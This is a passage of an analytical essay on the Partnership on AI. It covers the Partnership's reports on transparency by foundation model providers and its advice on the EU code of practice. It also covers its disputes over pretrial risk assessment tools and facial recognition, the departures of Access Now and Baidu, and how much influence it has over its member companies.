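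The Partnership developed the questions with a working group from 18 organisations. Pratt and Tanjaya then searched information that was public as of November 2024 on 12 providers. Seven offered open models: the Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. The other five, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI, offered restricted access. Pratt and Tanjaya divided four practices into 18 steps and rated 17 of the steps by how many providers had taken them. "Low" means one to three providers, or only partial efforts, "medium" means four to six, and "high" means seven or more.

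| Practice | Steps rated none | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Support and share research on effects on society | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Report incidents and breaches of policy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share user feedback | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Eleven of the 17 steps had low adoption or none. No provider had tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders, tracked watermarks or other identifiers, or systematically reported AI incidents to a third party. The two steps with high adoption were telling people how to give feedback and committing resources to research on social effects.

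Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason for it. User feedback, for instance, helps a company train its next model. Several companies also monitored for abuse, but few shared what they found. Anthropic was unusual in publishing an analysis of usage, which covered a million conversations with Claude. The Partnership usually works through voluntary norms, but Pratt and Tanjaya advised policymakers to consider rules where companies' incentives conflict with society's interests.

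The ratings may make the industry look better than it is because they record whether a provider takes a step, not how well. A company with a crude abuse filter scores the same as one with a good system. Five of the 12 providers also had employees in the working group, whose members commented on drafts, although the Partnership had the final say. But the ratings may also miss some work by Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI, which did not respond when the Partnership asked them to check its findings.

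The report also doesn't cover most of the guidance, including evaluation before release. A provider that takes one of the recommended steps may never have read the guidance. Companies that handle abuse reports or ask for feedback would probably do so without it.

The Partnership followed up in April 2026. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) notes that Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, this time on 13 providers. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. Other providers often lagged behind, but it is unclear how far behind they were on usage information, because the Partnership's web summary rates their progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

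The public had more information than ever on how people used AI and how it might affect jobs, but still could not tell how often harms and serious incidents occurred. Providers reported child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse was unknown. Providers had published no research on risks such as the abuse of workers who prepare their data. The Partnership was concerned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly let companies disclose information privately.

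*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an outside annual rating of developers, however, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from new indicators and newly rated companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Developers disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. The Partnership's baseline asks them to publish information on most of these subjects. The Partnership's finding of progress since 2025 can still be right, because a few leading companies can improve while the average stays low.

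### The EU code of practice

According to the Partnership on AI's annual report for 2025, a report from the US standards agency NIST cited the progress report. But the Partnership's main chance to influence binding rules was in Europe, where the EU's new AI Office was overseeing a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Independent experts released the first draft of the code in November 2024. That month, in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the Partnership on AI advised the office to keep revising the code, adjust it to different models and types of release, and include adapters, hosts and application developers as well as providers. It also presented its three new checklists as a way to inform the code.

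The European Commission published the final code in July 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models, not the wider range of organisations the Partnership had asked for. The strictest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk". Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a crude guide to danger, but a regulator can check it, unlike the Partnership's test of whether a model "greatly" exceeds current standards.

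The code's rules on deployment are closer to the developers' frameworks than to the Partnership's guidance. Companies that sign the safety chapter must define levels of risk in advance and decide which they will accept. They must not proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. The code and the Partnership's guidance share several ideas, including outside evaluation and incident reporting, but these were common in AI policy by 2024. The Partnership's published advice on the code was too general to trace to any particular provision.

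Open models remained difficult for both. Pratt and Tanjaya noted that the experts who wrote the code's second draft called it an "open question" how to monitor such models without harming the people who build on them. In 2026 the Partnership reported that open providers were still disclosing less about their models' effects because of practical obstacles to following the scientific and policy guidance.

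## Disputes inside the Partnership and departures from it

The best-documented dispute inside the Partnership was about software that courts use to decide whom to jail before trial. It began with Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which California passed on 28 August 2018. The state became the first in the US to vote to abolish cash bail, the money defendants pay to stay free until trial, according to Criminal Legal News' *Civil Rights Groups Urge Ending Use Pretrial Bail Risk Assessment Tools*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained that the law would instead require every county to use a risk assessment tool, which would classify each person arrested as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing a dangerous crime before trial.

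### How the tools work

Risk assessment tools are mostly simple statistical models. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* describes how they turn facts about a defendant, such as age, criminal history and questionnaire answers, into numbers and combine them into a score. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests might get a higher score than a 50-year-old with none. The tool then compares the score with fixed thresholds to put the person in a risk category, so the people who set the thresholds have a large influence on how many people stay in jail.

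Courts want to know whether someone will commit a crime, but the scores depend on data that mostly show whom the police arrested. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although both groups use it at similar rates. Court records may also not distinguish a defendant who fled from one who missed a hearing because the bus did not come.

The categories can mislead judges too. The Partnership on AI cited a study of one tool with five risk levels, in which only 35% of defendants at the highest level missed court or were rearrested before trial. A judge who jailed 100 such defendants would detain about 65 who would have done neither.

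### The dispute over S.B. 10

In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked academic partners to contribute to a joint statement on the law. The statement was for the Judicial Council of California, which was writing the rules for courts. One of those partners was the MIT Media Lab, where Rodrigo Ochigame was a graduate student. Ochigame described what followed in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019).

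Ochigame was a participant with strong views. The essay argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions, and Ochigame had volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group that opposed the tools. But the essay also quotes emails from the time, which are better evidence than memory.

Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the Partnership's draft statement on risk assessment tools in December 2018. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, whereas the statement focused on minimum requirements for using them, such as better data, staff training and later evaluation. One colleague wrote that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting it as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another argued that the presence of MIT and the ACLU gave the Partnership legitimacy, although no nonprofit had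 any power in it.

The researchers also had a political objection. MIT Media Lab's *AI isn’t a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror* argues that using machine predictions to make decisions about vulnerable people can move power "from the governed to the governing". Community groups fighting jail expansion warned of a feedback loop. If police make more arrests in one neighbourhood, its residents get longer records and higher scores, so courts detain more of them. Detention can then make convictions more likely and their next scores higher.

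Ochigame also accused the Partnership of trying to influence legislation while claiming not to lobby. This is the weaker part of the criticism, because the Judicial Council had invited comments on its draft rules and several nonprofits responded. Human Rights Watch (2018) objected to "profile-based" tools and to how much discretion the law gave judges. Upturn, a technology policy group, set out concerns with the AI Now Institute and others in *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018). The coalition warned that the rules could worsen racial disparities and allow more people to be jailed, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Digital, Community Groups Raise Serious Concerns About California Proposed Rules* (2018). Upturn and AI Now were both partners but still took a stronger position than the Partnership did.

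### How the text changed

According to Ochigame, the staff responded to the criticism by adding a sentence to the final version saying that many experts thought courts could never justly detain people on their risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and said it was easy to make because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools.

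The Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the 26 April press release for its report, contains almost the same sentence. But Ochigame does not mention the stronger statements around it. An "overwhelming majority" of the experts consulted agreed that the tools were not ready for decisions to jail people. The Partnership recommended that policymakers either avoid the tools for such decisions or find ways to meet ten largely unfulfilled requirements.

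The Partnership on AI went further in the full report, saying it did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. It wanted governments to reject tools whose makers kept them secret, and to have the rest audited by outside bodies that included former prisoners and public defenders. It also advised legislatures to compare the tools with other possible reforms, not only with cash bail. This answered part of the Media Lab's criticism, since a tool can be fairer than cash bail and still worse than releasing more people.

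The Partnership opposed using the existing tools to detain people, but it did not call for a permanent ban. It thought courts might reasonably use the tools to release more people automatically. Its members could not agree whether a better tool could ever justify detention without an individual hearing. Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report, also writes on his homepage that the group agreed on what the tools would need, but not on whether using them could ever be right.

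This compromise won support from both sides. Logan Koepke of Upturn said in the press release that Upturn knew of no US jurisdiction close to meeting the ten requirements. Four days later, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation and leading backer of pretrial risk assessment, agreed with the report's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). The requirements could be read by opponents as a reason to stop using the tools or by supporters as a list of improvements to make, which was the reading the Media Lab researchers had feared.

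Ochigame quotes only fragments of the draft, so it is unclear whether the recommendation to avoid the tools was already in it or was added later, perhaps because of objections like these. Either way, the published report was much more critical than readers of the essay would expect.

S.B. 10 never took effect. Opponents forced a referendum, which put it on hold in January 2019, and California's voters rejected the law in November 2020.

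In April 2020, the Partnership took a firmer position on another tool, publishing a paper that argued officials should not use PATTERN to help choose which federal prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic. The US attorney general wanted to use the tool, which predicts whether prisoners will be rearrested, for these decisions. An earlier version had put 30% of white men in the lowest risk category but only 7% of Black men.

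### Why the Media Lab stayed

In December 2018, Ochigame and colleagues also urged Joichi Ito, the Lab's director, to leave the Partnership. Ochigame argued that academic and nonprofit members should quit, publicly explain why and form a rival alliance. A colleague suggested giving the money the Lab spent supporting the Partnership to groups doing more substantial work on criminal justice.

Ito shared some of their concerns. He complained in a message to David Siegel, co-chair of a hedge fund, that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as risk scores for bail. The following month, according to Ochigame, Ito and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, a founding co-chair of the Partnership, discussed how promoting AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". Ito wrote that Suleyman had originally meant the group to be much more substantive. Neither man responded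 to The Intercept's requests for comment.

Ochigame says the Lab stayed because its alliances with companies were too convenient to give up. Ito was seeking money from technology and finance executives, including Siegel, while criticising their businesses in a friendly way. The emails show that Ito was dissatisfied, but not why the Lab remained a member. Ito resigned from MIT in 2019 over financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the Lab was still a partner in 2025, so Ito's fundraising cannot be the whole explanation.

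### Access Now's resignation

Facial recognition divided the partners more sharply, because some sold it. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known suppliers, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF had led or supported campaigns to ban it, as VentureBeat (2020) reported.

The Partnership did not take a side. In February 2020 it published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, a paper with an interactive graphic. According to the Partnership's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), the paper was meant to give policymakers, journalists and the public a shared vocabulary for discussing the technology.

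Access Now, the digital rights group, had joined about a year before it resigned. When it announced its membership, it wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It hoped to help create and enforce ways to hold people accountable for harm to human rights. The Partnership had no enforcement power, so some disappointment was likely from the start.

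On 13 October 2020 Access Now published its letter of resignation. It thanked the Partnership for a good learning experience and made these complaints:

- **Civil society:** it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play" in the Partnership.
- **Companies:** it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies, or got them to consult civil society systematically.
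- **Publications:** partners disagreed so much that the resulting documents were of little use to an organisation with strong positions.

In its last complaint, Access Now said it preferred human rights impact assessments and "red lines" (uses of AI that nobody should allow) to approaches based on ethics or risk management. It also wanted an outright ban on technologies that enable mass surveillance, such as facial recognition. It concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match this position, and that it could achieve more elsewhere because more governments had become open to bans.

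### Terah Lyons's reply

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, answered in an interview with VentureBeat. She said the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour and hoped to see results over the next year. She added that reaching consensus among such different organisations was difficult and could not be rushed. She described the Partnership as a young nonprofit that had done only two years of programme work, and called the experience "a learning journey for us".

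Lyons also said the groundwork had begun to show results in "incremental choices" by corporate members. Her example was companies such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. She said that work on fairness, accountability and transparency had also influenced how companies dealt with these problems internally, but declined to name the companies.

On facial recognition, Lyons said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact. Lyons said it would not always be best placed to take a stance, but could still help inform debate and let its members discuss hard questions directly with each other. VentureBeat also asked about the concentration of power in large technology companies, a week after a congressional report on the subject. Lyons said that the Partnership had not produced research on AI's role in this or formed a committee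 on it.

### How well the complaints hold up

Access Now did not give examples of how civil society's role had shrunk, and Lyons did not directly answer the claim in published remarks. The membership figures do not support it. According to the Partnership's lists, the number of nonprofits other than broadcasters rose from 48 in January 2020 to 52 in February 2021. The number of companies fell from 22 to 17, not counting *The New York Times*, which the Partnership reclassified as media.

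But those membership figures don't show who influenced the Partnership. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its staff's policy papers, so outsiders had little way to find out. The deepfake contest gives some support to Access Now's position, since Facebook had not followed the steering committee's advice on releasing the winning code.

Other campaigners had better experiences. In the Partnership's report for 2019, Sam Gregory of WITNESS said that the Partnership's media work had helped WITNESS and other partners prepare for malicious synthetic media. The Partnership chose which comments to print, but WITNESS also stayed, which suggests that it found the work useful. Companies and human rights groups wanted many of the same things on synthetic media, which was not true of facial recognition.

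The complaint about companies is stronger. The deepfake contest was Facebook's own project, so Facebook's participation is poor evidence that the Partnership changed its behaviour. Outsiders could not check the work with unnamed companies. Some of that work may have mattered, and a group that had been a member for only a year might not have seen it. But the contest was the only example Lyons named when she defended the Partnership against the charge that it had no effect on companies.

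In June 2020, during the US racial justice protests, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. In *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020), Access Now credited years of pressure from civil society groups, investors and others. Access Now had taken part in such campaigns, so it had reason to favor this explanation, but the timing makes public pressure a more likely cause than the neutral paper the Partnership had published four months earlier. The episode also gave Access Now a practical reason to put its effort into campaigning.

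Access Now was right that the Partnership's publications did not suit its aims. A body that includes both sellers of facial recognition and groups trying to ban it will struggle to recommend a ban. A shared vocabulary can still be useful to a legislator who has to understand the technology, but developing one is a poor use of time for a group that has already decided what the law should be.

The Partnership's different treatment of pretrial tools and facial recognition fits Ochigame's argument that it found criticism easier where its major companies had little to lose. It may also have treated them differently because almost all the experts it consulted thought the pretrial tools were not ready, whereas its members openly disagreed about facial recognition. The two explanations are hard to separate, since selling facial recognition was part of the reason some members disagreed.

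The Partnership could have treated facial recognition as it had treated the pretrial tools, by publishing minimum requirements and recording where its members disagreed. This would have given legislators more than terminology, but Access Now would probably still have left, because it wanted a ban rather than risk management.

### Baidu's exit

Baidu had left more quietly four months earlier. The search company joined in 2018 as the first member from China, and the Partnership on AI announced this in English and Chinese. It described the admission as the beginning of its entrance into China and promised to add more Chinese members. Lyons said any conversation about the future of AI that did not involve China was "an incomplete conversation". Baidu's AI leaders were to join the working groups, and its president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said the company looked forward to learning from its international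 peers.

On 18 June 2020, Knight reported in Wired that Baidu had left the Partnership. No other Chinese company had joined by then. Baidu reportedly cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. Lyons confirmed that Baidu had given a weaker financial outlook as its reason, and said Baidu hoped to return in 2021. Baidu said it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal.

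Baidu could easily have afforded membership. Its revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, and even at $352,000, the highest average contribution consistent with Knight's figures, a year's membership would have cost about 0.002% of that. But a company looking for savings may still cancel a small expense if it sees little benefit.

Knight pointed to worsening relations between the United States and China as another possible factor. The US government had tightened trade restrictions on leading Chinese AI companies that it accused of supplying surveillance technology, though the restrictions had not affected Baidu. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Knight that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. This explains why membership had become awkward, but Triolo did not say it was why Baidu left.

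Later retellings were more definite than Knight's Wired report. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a summary of the report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that experts believed the departure had more to do with the tensions than with money.

The Partnership's membership lists offer some indirect support for Baidu's explanation. Six other companies disappeared from them between January 2020 and February 2021: Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. None of them was Chinese, so companies were leaving in that period without any geopolitical reason. But their reasons may have differed from Baidu's, and the two explanations for Baidu are compatible, because a company is more likely to cut a membership that has also become politically uncomfortable.

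Baidu did not return. The Partnership kept some links with China through research institutions, including the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, which was on the partner list by February 2021. But the Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) counted 68 of its 95 partners in North America and only nine in Asia.

The loss mattered most for advice that works only if competitors follow it too, such as delaying publication of a dangerous method. The Partnership can still publish advice that anyone may follow, but without Chinese developers in the discussion, it cannot learn what they would accept or ask them to commit. However, TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, endorsed the synthetic media framework in 2023 without being on the partner list.

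### Departures without a public explanation

Access Now and Baidu both gave reasons for leaving. Other well-known organisations have disappeared from the Partnership's lists without any apparent public explanation.

| Organisation | January 2020 | February 2021 | 2025 | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | None known |
| Amnesty International | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | None known |
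| Access Now | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Letter of October 2020 |
| Baidu | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Cost and finances |
| EFF | Listed | Listed | Not listed | None known |
| ACLU | Listed | Listed | Listed | |
| AI Now Institute | Listed | Listed | Listed | |

The dates of some departures are uncertain. VentureBeat described Human Rights Watch and Amnesty as members in October 2020. Human Rights Watch had been missing from the Partnership's list that January, so the reporter may have used old information, or the Partnership may have left it off by mistake. If Amnesty was still a member in October, it left within the next four months, around the time of Access Now's resignation.

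It is not clear whether these groups left for the same reason as Access Now. All three wanted strict limits on surveillance, and in June 2021 Amnesty International (2021) joined Access Now, Human Rights Watch and more than 170 other organisations in calling for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. This shared campaign does not show why any of them left the Partnership, and nonprofits can also let a membership lapse because staff move on or priorities change.

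Satisfied members sometimes leave as well. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, was on the January 2020 list but was no longer listed a year later, even though one of its directors had praised the Partnership's "invaluable spaces" in the same report as the 2020 list.

Not all the critics left. In 2025 the Partnership on AI still listed AI Now and Upturn, which had opposed California's draft rules, and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression. The ACLU had fought facial recognition as hard as many of the groups that left, and a member of its staff sat on the Partnership's board.

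## What hold the Partnership has over its member companies

The ACLU campaigned against facial recognition while it was a member of the Partnership, and Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology while they were members. Membership did not require either side to change. If the Partnership influences companies, it must do so indirectly, through the vocabulary they share, the pledges they make, the critics they meet or the regulators who use its material.

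### Words and pledges

A shared vocabulary can change conduct by making people notice a choice. A product team that knows the difference between direct and indirect disclosure may ask whether its video tool needs a visible label as well as hidden metadata. A product change that the team traces to the Partnership's terms would be good evidence of this. The case studies on synthetic media use the terms often but describe few such changes, and CBC wrote that its existing standards already contained the principles it applied. New terms are also easy to adopt, because a company can use them to describe what it already does.

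Outsiders can hold a company to a public pledge. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, Rebecca Finlay recalls asking partners to sign on to the synthetic media framework and say, "I will disclose how I am using synthetic media". But the only things supporters definitely promised were meetings and a yearly case study, which most did not keep up.

Showing that a pledge had worked would require comparing a company's labelling before and after it signed, or comparing signatories with similar companies that had not signed. The Partnership has published no such comparison. The closest substitute is Indicator's audit, in which Pinterest did as well as the best of the supporters, although it never endorsed the framework.

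Other voluntary schemes have similar trouble. The G7 countries back a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that the first round of reports was useful inside and outside the companies. But the framework was so flexible that the reports were hard to compare, and its purpose and audience were unclear. The Partnership's case studies have the same weakness.

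Companies also make pledges outside the Partnership. In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that left some questions open. In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. Because so many pledges overlap, it is difficult to credit an improvement to any one of them.

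### Meetings with critics

The MacArthur Foundation reports that many of the people the Partnership brings together would rarely meet otherwise. Such contact could matter most early in a project. If a human rights worker warns a video company that its planned metadata would reveal where an activist was filming, the engineers can remove the location before launch. After launch, they would have to change a product people were using, and some activists might already be in danger.

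Convincing evidence would be a design document that mentions such a meeting, or an employee's account of what changed afterwards. Little such evidence is public. Terah Lyons declined in 2020 to name the companies whose internal practices she thought the Partnership had influenced. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best-documented case, Facebook did not follow the steering committee's main advice on releasing the winning code.

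People may also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Rosie Campbell, who led the white paper on publication, later worked at OpenAI, but no public evidence shows whether this affected what the company published.

The lack of evidence is less damaging here than it is for pledges, because outsiders can test whether a platform labels videos but cannot observe a private conversation. Company staff may speak frankly only because the conversation is private. Contact with critics could therefore have had some effect that nobody has recorded, but the Partnership cannot expect outsiders to believe this without evidence.

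### Material for regulators

The Partnership could have its strongest influence on companies through regulators, because companies must follow a norm once regulators turn it into law. The Partnership has given material to the Federal Trade Commission, the standards agency NIST, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and a joint US–EU council on trade and technology, according to the MacArthur Foundation. In October 2023 it set up a 14-member committee to steer its policy work.

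A rule shows the Partnership's influence if it contains something that appeared first in the Partnership's work, preferably with an official confirming the source. By that standard, the citations from NIST and the White House show only that officials knew the work. The Partnership's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* counts the organisation among nearly 1,000 stakeholders who helped to develop the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Taking part alongside that many contributors is weak evidence of influence.

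In a September 2026 Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science and technology minister urge the United Nations to build a common baseline for safety from existing frameworks. The article recommends documents from the OECD, the G7, UNESCO and the 2024 Seoul summit, and technical standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, but none of the Partnership's own guidance. Finlay may have wanted to avoid promoting her organisation, but governments also have an obvious reason to start from texts they negotiated themselves.

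### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that these channels exist and still expect them to fail when a company has much to lose. The argument has four steps:

1. Following a norm costs a company something.
2. The Partnership cannot inspect, fine or expel a company for breaking it.
3. Companies fund the Partnership and can leave.
4. The Partnership will therefore publish only what those companies can accept.

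Companies have more reason to follow some norms than others. User feedback helps a company improve its model, so the company loses little overall by asking for it. Publishing how often people misuse the model brings bad publicity and few new customers. Pratt and Tanjaya listed misaligned incentives among the five main challenges in documenting the effects of foundation models. Attitudes inside companies can add to the problem. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that AI practitioners tend to disregard ethical work when they think it hinders the growth of their systems. The first step therefore holds for the norms that companies would not follow anyway, which most need outside pressure.

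The governance rules on the Partnership on AI's website do not provide for inspections, fines or expulsion. Its board may still be able to end a membership, as nonprofit boards often can, but the Partnership is not publicly known to have expelled any member for ignoring its guidance.

The Partnership's one possible sanction is publicity. Pratt and Tanjaya wanted their report to "drive accountability" for the practices it covered. But they rated each practice by how many providers had adopted it, so no company had a poor rating of its own to explain to customers or journalists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, scores developers individually.

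The Partnership has since shown more interest in measurement. In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub and a report called "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress", which it presented as a global standard for judging whether AI systems are ethical, safe and trustworthy. Earlier that year it published several papers on AI assurance (checks that give others reason to trust a system), including one on why companies would pay for outside checks. Regular public scores for named companies would put more pressure on them than another set of recommendations.

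### When it pays a company to comply

Publicity matters because it can make ignoring a norm more expensive than following it. To use invented figures, suppose that labelling AI-generated videos properly costs a platform $2 million a year in engineering and lost viewing, and that it would lose $10 million in advertising if outsiders exposed it for failing to do so. A platform that cares only about money will label the videos if the chance of exposure in a given year is greater than 20%.

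| Situation | Chance of exposure in a year | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Does labelling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rarely test the platform | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Journalists test it regularly | 30% | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Tests are rare, but a regulator can impose a large fine | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |

The break-even chance of exposure is 20%, since a fifth of $10 million is $2 million. If the loss is $10 million only because the platform had publicly promised to label its videos, and would be $6 million without the pledge, then the break-even chance without the pledge is 33%. The pledge therefore changes the platform's decision only if the chance of exposure is between 20% and 33%. Below 20%, the platform saves money by making the promise and breaking it. Above 33%, labelling saves money even without a promise.

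Real companies are more complicated than this example. Their employees may not want to deceive viewers, and reliable labels may attract some customers. A company can also reduce its loss by quietly withdrawing its support for the norm before anyone tests it. But the example shows how a company can make a sincere pledge and still comply poorly when the people who sign the pledge do not control the engineering budget.

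Public exposure may in practice do companies little harm. The bad publicity from Indicator's first audit evidently did not lead every platform to fix its labels, since Instagram failed to label most of the test images in the second audit.

### What the companies' money can buy

The Partnership's rules prevent a company from earmarking its main contribution for a project, so it cannot openly pay for a particular conclusion. It can still decline to renew its membership, as Baidu did in 2020. Several other companies disappeared from the membership list around the same time with little public attention, which suggests that leaving has few consequences for a company.

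Losing one typical member company would not ruin the Partnership. A company giving $350,000 a year, about the highest average consistent with Knight's figures, would account for roughly 4% of the Partnership's 2024 revenue. If every company had left at the end of 2024 and foundations had kept giving as much as they did that year, 47% of revenue, the Partnership would have had about $4.2 million a year to cover $8.4 million in annual spending. Its net assets of $7.2 million could have filled the gap for about 21 months, if it was free to spend them.

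The companies therefore have more bargaining power as a group than individually. But losing Google or Microsoft would hurt the Partnership more than its financial accounts suggest, because access to such companies is its main attraction for campaigners and foundations. Opening the corporate board seats to firms other than the founders, and later appointing a chair from the BBC, made the Partnership less dependent on any one founder but no less dependent on companies in general.

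### Has it published anything that companies dislike?

The Partnership's record only partly fits the sceptic's conclusion. It criticised pretrial tools more harshly than any other product, but none of its major companies sold them, and it stayed neutral on facial recognition. It also proposed that platforms have a duty to publish their detection and error rates, then dropped this from the final synthetic media framework. No public record shows who asked for that change, so corporate pressure is a plausible but unproven explanation.

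The best evidence against the sceptic is the 2025 progress report on foundation models, in which the Partnership on AI gave mostly low ratings and advised policymakers to consider rules. Four of the companies it covered, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, were founding partners. In 2026 the Partnership added that private disclosure could not create the trust that public transparency makes possible, a message that companies that preferred to report privately to governments would hardly have chosen.

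Finlay's article that September went further than the Partnership's 2023 guidance, which had set no capability thresholds. She and her co-author wanted developers to release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents. This challenged the industry less than it might have in 2023, because several heads of AI companies had publicly called for slower development the week before. The article was also an opinion piece and did not commit any partner.

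The Partnership publishes things that companies would rather not read, but in its main publications it has not asked a founding company to withdraw a profitable product. Its criticism of companies has mostly concerned the industry as a whole, which lets each company agree that others should do better. The board approves the research plan, and some subjects may never get its approval. One possible example is how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, on which the Partnership had produced no research by 2020.

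### Legitimacy without power

Critics also charge that the nonprofits lend the companies their good reputation and get little in return. In *The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) compares the Partnership to the Smoke and Fumes Committee, which American oil companies used from the 1940s to study pollution. According to the article, several of the Partnership's academic and nonprofit members concluded that they were there to legitimise the effort rather than to be heard. Access Now's letter and the emails from the MIT Media Lab support part of this account, though other nonprofits stayed.

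The comparison with oil has limits. Kherroubi Garcia faults the oil industry for concealing what it knew about the effects of carbon emissions, whereas the Partnership publishes its conclusions and its members include organisations that openly attack the companies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published the article despite being a partner itself, though this does not show that the institute has any influence over the companies.

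Wider research on corporate influence supports the charge. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues review evidence that the share of papers with an author from a big technology company at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. They argue that companies use money, jobs and conference sponsorship to shape which questions researchers ask. They suggest that researchers refuse some corporate funding, form unions and support whistleblowers. They are openly campaigning for change and do not discuss the Partnership, but their review explains why a forum could favour companies even if nobody there gave instructions.

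A board's composition may reveal little about its influence. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count seven people with corporate affiliations on the 12-member NeurIPS board in 2025, a larger share than on the Partnership's evenly divided board. Yet NeurIPS can make authors complete a checklist because they want it to accept their papers. The Partnership has no comparable reward to withhold, so holding half its board seats does not give campaigners an equal say in what companies do.

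Defenders reply that a weak forum is better than none. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told the MacArthur Foundation that social media companies had built their systems without input from civil society, and that including it earlier might have reduced the serious consequences. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft similarly argued for hearing from civil society groups before problems become part of a system. Both men have helped to run or guide the Partnership's work, and MacArthur has given it $2.6 million since 2017, so none of the three is independent of it. Still, WITNESS helped secure a framework that addresses toolmakers and platforms as well as the people who make the content.

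Whether membership is worth the nonprofits' time depends largely on what they would do otherwise. If they would have no access to company engineers, even a small improvement may justify a few meetings a year. If their staff would spend the same days campaigning for a law, the forum has to achieve more. Their membership could also weaken such a campaign by helping companies argue that they are already dealing with the problem. Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledged this use of voluntary rules.

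Some groups, such as the ACLU, do both, but one with two policy staff may not be able to. The Partnership could reduce the risk of false legitimacy by recording who disagreed with a document and why, as it partly did in the pretrial report. Readers could then see which recommendations the nonprofits supported.

### Bodies with other powers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 for firms that build the most capable models. Its members exchange information on threats and work together on safety research. Companies may find it easier to share sensitive findings without campaigners present, but nobody in the forum represents the people the models affect. The forum has no publicly known power to fine its members.

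On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would be more like a regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would at first volunteer to submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities. Once the process had proved itself, they would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States.

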